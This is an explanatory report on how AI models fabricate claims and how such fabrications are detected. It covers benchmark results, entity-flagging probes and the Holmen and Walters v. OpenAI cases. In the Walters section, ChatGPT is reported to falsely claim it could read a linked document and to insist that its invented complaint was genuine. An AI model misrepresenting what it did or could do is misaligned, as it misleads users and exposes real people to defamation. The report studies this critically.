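Searching before writing gives the model a source to copy from. If a model looks up Ellingrud first, it will probably write 1871. But once it has written 1874, a later search cannot remove the date. At best, the model corrects it further on. The false claim may also steer the next search. A model that has already written that Ellingrud won a medal might search for her acceptance speech instead of checking that the medal exists.

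Searching for sources after the text is written can correct 1874 to 1871, even if the model was confident in the wrong year. It also checks the speech separately from the medal, so the medal claim doesn't make a follow-on error about the speech seem more credible. The two claims still have to be corrected together, because deleting only the medal claim would leave a sentence about an award that the text no longer mentions.

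SAFE, BAFE and the HalluHard judge only judge whether claims are supported, so a person or another program has to decide what to do with unsupported claims. Deleting them all can work well. With the checker assumed earlier, which misjudges 10 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, a text with 5 percent false claims would end up with about 0.6 percent and lose a tenth of its true claims. By comparison, the consistency filter that Bouchard and colleagues applied to Gemini's biographies removed nearly two-fifths of the true claims. But a text on an obscure subject would lose far more than a tenth, because few documents exist to support its true claims.

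EVER can search after each sentence, which combines some of the advantages of both approaches because the model can correct a claim before building on it.

Even when a model searches before writing, its claims still need to be checked afterwards against the text of the sources it cites. With search, nearly half of GPT-5.2's claims about research cited a real paper that did not fully support them. Such errors are harder for a reader to notice than an invented reference, because the link works and the paper is on the right subject.

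## Fabrications about real people and events

Most of the detection scores so far are averages over many kinds of false claim. The biography scores, for instance, cover both a wrong birth year for a film star and an invented medal for an obscure explorer, and a check can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

### Obscure subjects and invented ones

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle subjects they know little about. A language model wrote 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages at ten levels of prominence, judged by how well other pages link to them. When GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet answered questions about the least prominent pages, they were wrong more often. Llama 3.1 405B's error rate stayed fairly steady, but it declined more of the questions.

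The researchers also asked about things that do not exist. They made 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing parts of real names, and checked them against databases. Language models then invented 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and a web search confirmed that the names were unused. A model accepted an invented name if its answer treated the thing as real. The last column shows how often the same models declined the real Wikipedia questions:

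| Model | Accepted invented species and medicines | Accepted invented businesses, events and products | Declined real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% | 83% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 15% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 8% |

The two Llama 3.1 models seem to avoid fabrication partly by declining many questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3 Sonnet declined as many questions about real things as Llama 3.1 405B and still accepted five times as many invented species and medicines. The paper's text describes the businesses, events and products as the harder set, but its figures show that the species and medicines were harder for all 13 models, probably because a Latin name built from real parts looks more familiar than the name of a made-up shop.

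None of the invented names were for people, and the models date from 2024. The test also measures how often models make things up, so it doesn't show whether a check would catch those fabrications. Real but obscure subjects may be riskier than invented ones. In HalluHard, newer models guessed more often about little-known artworks and papers than about invented ones.

### True facts about the wrong person

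A biography can be false even when a source supports every claim in it. A biography that merged two men named Dick Hanley gave one man's year of birth (1936) and the other's year of death (1970), so a reader would conclude that one man died at about 34.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* tested this with 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. A program retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each name, and the model used them to write a biography with citations. The passages often covered several people, so the search itself gave the model facts about different people that it could mix up.

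The paper's stricter score, D-FActScore, works in three steps:

1. Sort the claims into groups that a reader would take to be about the same person.
2. Find the real person who best fits each group.
3. Count a claim as supported only if that person's Wikipedia page supports it.

A biography of the explorer John Hemming, for example, combined facts about three men. It scored 100 percent when each claim could be checked against any page, and 71 percent when all the claims had to be true of the same man.

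Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models in both ways. An automatic version of the stricter score then went over the same texts:

| Model | Each claim alone, people | One person per biography, people | One person per biography, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 88.5% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 86.4% |

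About one in six of Llama's claims was true only of someone else with the same name. Llama scored higher than Tulu on the ordinary measure but lower on the stricter one, apparently because it copied accurately from the passages without distinguishing between the people they described. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. The automatic version of the stricter measure was too lenient with all three models, so even a checker designed for this error misses some cases.

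Citations don't stop a model from mixing up people who share a name, since each citation can lead to a page that supports its sentence even if the pages are about different people. Llama 2 70B Chat did barely better than the 13B version at telling namesakes apart, though models released since 2023 may do so more reliably.

Besides mixing up people, a text can combine true claims into a false one by connecting them wrongly, as in the paper's example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. The false "because" would not count against the text in either score.

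### False events in summaries

*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in summaries when given the original text. Its test set contains 600 summaries of passages of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens from Chinese and English books. Half contain errors. Models made some of these errors while summarising normally, and the researchers had other models plant the rest.

The errors were of eight types, including wrong names, wrong numbers, events that contradict the story and events in the wrong order. A model got credit for finding an error only if its explanation identified the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's best result was on event errors, of which it found 78.71 percent, and GPT-5.2-chat's best was on numerical errors, of which it found 82.81 percent. GPT-5.2-chat found only 36.25 percent of errors in the order of events, and false causes were also among the hardest errors for all the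 models. In a news story, an error in the order of events could wrongly place an official's resignation before the start of an investigation instead of after it.

Longer texts made the task harder for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in distinguishing flawed summaries from sound ones fell from 75.5 percent at 16,000 tokens to 67 percent at 100,000, while DeepSeek-v4-flash's rose from 78.5 to 83 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent. There were only 100 summaries at the greatest length, and the error range for Claude's score there is 58 to 76 percent.

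The researchers also cut each summary into short pieces and compared each piece with the matching part of the book. GPT-5.2-chat improved slightly, but DeepSeek-V3 fell from 68 percent to about the level of guessing at 64,000 tokens. A whole summary counted as false if the checker judged any piece false, so the checker's own mistakes added up as the number of pieces grew, which is again compounding in the mildest sense.

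The test uses fictional events and always gives the model the right source, so it resembles the last step of a retrieval check, after a search has found the right document. It doesn't measure whether a search would find reliable documents about a real event, or whether a model could identify a false event from memory.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

Retrieval takes time, and most checks start only after the answer is complete. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. For each token i, the probe reads the model's hidden state hᵢ and computes

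pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

The probe learns w and b from labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits might be wrong.

To get the labels, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for the names, dates, places and citations in thousands of long answers. A person who labelled 50 of these items agreed with Claude on 84 percent. In a separate test with planted errors, Claude found 80.6 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged items. The researchers also graded the probes against these labels, so the results are less exact than their decimal places imply.

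The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on long answers to factual questions. The stronger probe also trains a small set of extra parameters inside the model:

| Method | AUROC | Inventions caught when 10% of real items are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Stronger probe | 0.90 | 72% |

On medical questions outside its training data, the stronger probe reached 0.91, while semantic entropy reached only 0.60. Even so, more than half of the probe's warnings could be wrong in a long text. If the text contained 1,000 names, dates and citations, of which 100 were invented, the probe would flag 72 of the invented items and 90 real ones at the setting in the table.

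Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model mid-answer and make it decline. On short factual questions, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing false answers meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct ones. They do not consider the method ready for practical use.

Like other probes, this one needs access to a model's hidden states, but that model can be different from the one that wrote the text. Across five open models, using a different model usually lowered AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. In principle, a user could run a chatbot's answer through an open model with a probe attached, though the experiments didn't include commercial chatbots.

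The main errors the method misses are false relations between real things. For example, Dick Hanley's name and both of his dates are real, and only their combination is false. The researchers acknowledge this limit in general terms but did not test merged biographies. Their biography prompts were about famous people, so it is also unclear how well the probes work on obscure ones.

### The false account of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

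Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway. According to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*, he asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" in August 2024, among other prompts. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and was serving a 21-year sentence.

None of this happened, and nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, according to the complaint that the privacy group noyb (2025) filed for him with the Norwegian data protection authority. But Holmen does come from Trondheim and does have three sons, and the age gap in the answer was close to the real gap between two of them. ChatGPT invented the deaths, the pond where they supposedly happened, the trial, the sentence and the shock to the nation. The last three elaborate on the deaths, much as Ellingrud's speech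 elaborates on her medal.

noyb recorded only one answer. Without others from the same version of ChatGPT, nobody can tell whether the story was stable or changed from one run to the next.

In the complaint, dated 20 March 2025, noyb argued that OpenAI broke the European rule that personal data must be accurate. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI replied that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since updated its models. noyb noted that a newer version searches the web and might be less likely to repeat the story. It is unclear whether the authority has ruled.

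### Walters v. OpenAI

The record is much fuller for a false accusation against Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, a journalist on the foundation's board and a friend of Walters, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what followed:

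1. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately.
2. In a new chat, he pasted only a link. ChatGPT answered that it couldn't open it.
3. He pasted the link again. This time ChatGPT described a lawsuit over embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer, without a name.
4. He asked again whether it could read the document. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters.
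5. He asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT produced one.
6. He objected that the reply had nothing to do with the document. ChatGPT insisted that it was a genuine complaint against Walters.

The foundation, its founder Alan Gottlieb and Walters are all real, and the foundation had just filed a lawsuit. But Walters was never its treasurer, and Gottlieb had not sued him. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Walters says ChatGPT also accused him of manipulating financial records and bank statements.

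The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have included the real lawsuit. The accurate summary came from the text that Riehl had pasted in.

Unusually, there is a record of repeated attempts. The next day, Riehl and Walters each re-entered Riehl's prompts word for word, and ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation. This is weaker evidence than a proper set of samples because there were very few attempts, and the accusation's absence could mean either that ChatGPT declined or that it invented something else. ChatGPT did repeat the accusation several times in the original chat, but its earlier answers were in the context, so those repetitions were not independent.

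Riehl also searched online himself and found nothing about embezzlement by Walters, which didn't settle the matter. He then phoned Gottlieb, who told him the story was made up.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). One reason was that Riehl had not believed the output. Another, according to the think tank AEI, was that ChatGPT had warned him about errors and told him it could not open the link. The judge also found that Walters had offered no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would use, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog. A future plaintiff might therefore try to show that careful developers use a particular check and that the defendant left it out. Tedone (2026) also points to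 questions the case left unresolved in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*.

### An invented court citation

In the same chat, ChatGPT gave Riehl an invented court citation, Gottlieb v. Walters, with a case number and what looked like the full text of the complaint. Walters states that neither the case nor the complaint exists. Both names belong to real people. When Riehl searched for the case number, he found that it belonged to an unrelated case. For this citation too, the only repeats on record are the new chats from the following day.

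Such citations combine two kinds of error, an invented lawsuit and an existing number that belongs to something else. HalluHard's legal questions test newer models for both.

### Which checks have evidence behind them

Nobody ran any of the three checks on Holmen's or Walters's case, so the table mentions these cases only for what people recorded at the time. Many of the other results come from tests that mixed several kinds of fabrication:

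| Fabrication | Comparing samples | Separate questions | Checking sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail about a famous person | Not tested separately. Bouchard and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.73–0.80 for famous and obscure people together | Single examples only. ChatGPT gave Hillary Clinton's birthplace correctly when Dhuliawala and colleagues asked for it separately | Not tested separately. BAFE agreed with people on 89% of claims in 18 biographies |
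| Invented detail about an obscure person | Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy beat GPT-4's own judgement on 150 claims about 21 people with little coverage | Dhuliawala and colleagues found it less accurate than a search-based system on very rare facts | Min and colleagues found web support for 3 of 30 claims that Wikipedia did not support, so some warnings are false alarms |
| Merged namesakes | Not tested | Not tested | Checking each claim alone misses the error. Requiring one person per biography cut Llama's score from 94.8% to 78.4% in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* |
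| Recent event | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested on real events. With the source supplied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 78.71% of event errors in *LongNovel* |
| Event that never happened | Not tested on events. Chauhan found an AUROC of at most 0.59 on questions that have no answer | Not tested | Not tested. Riehl's own search found nothing about the accusation against Walters |
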